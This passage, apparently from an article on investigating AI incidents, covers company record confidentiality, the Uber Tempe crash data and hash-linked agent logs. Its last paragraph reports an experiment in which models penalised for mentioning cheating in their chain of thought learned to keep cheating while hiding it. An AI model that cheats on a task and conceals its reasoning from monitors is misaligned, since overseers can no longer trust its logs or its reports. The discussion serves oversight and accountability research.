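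Companies also have reasons to keep prompts, reasoning and designs confidential. They can still share such material with an official investigator, as Uber did in the Tempe investigation when it provided its software's records and a playback of the sensor data. But the investigator then has to trust the company's records. The NTSB could compare the speeds and other vehicle movements with data from Volvo's own equipment in the car. It had no second source for the classifications, because Uber's software had switched off Volvo's pedestrian detection.

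Linking records with hashes makes it harder for an agent to alter its log, but Shah and Kathrotia's design doesn't protect against a company that can rewrite the entire store. They mention another system that can publish a short hash of its records on a public ledger. If a company did this before an incident, an investigator could later check that the records hadn't changed since then, without their contents being made public.

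Developers may also make the records less informative through how they use them. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for writing about cheating in their chain of thought, and the models learned to hide the cheating. A company that wants its agents' reasoning to remain useful as evidence therefore has a good reason not to train them to make that reasoning look better.
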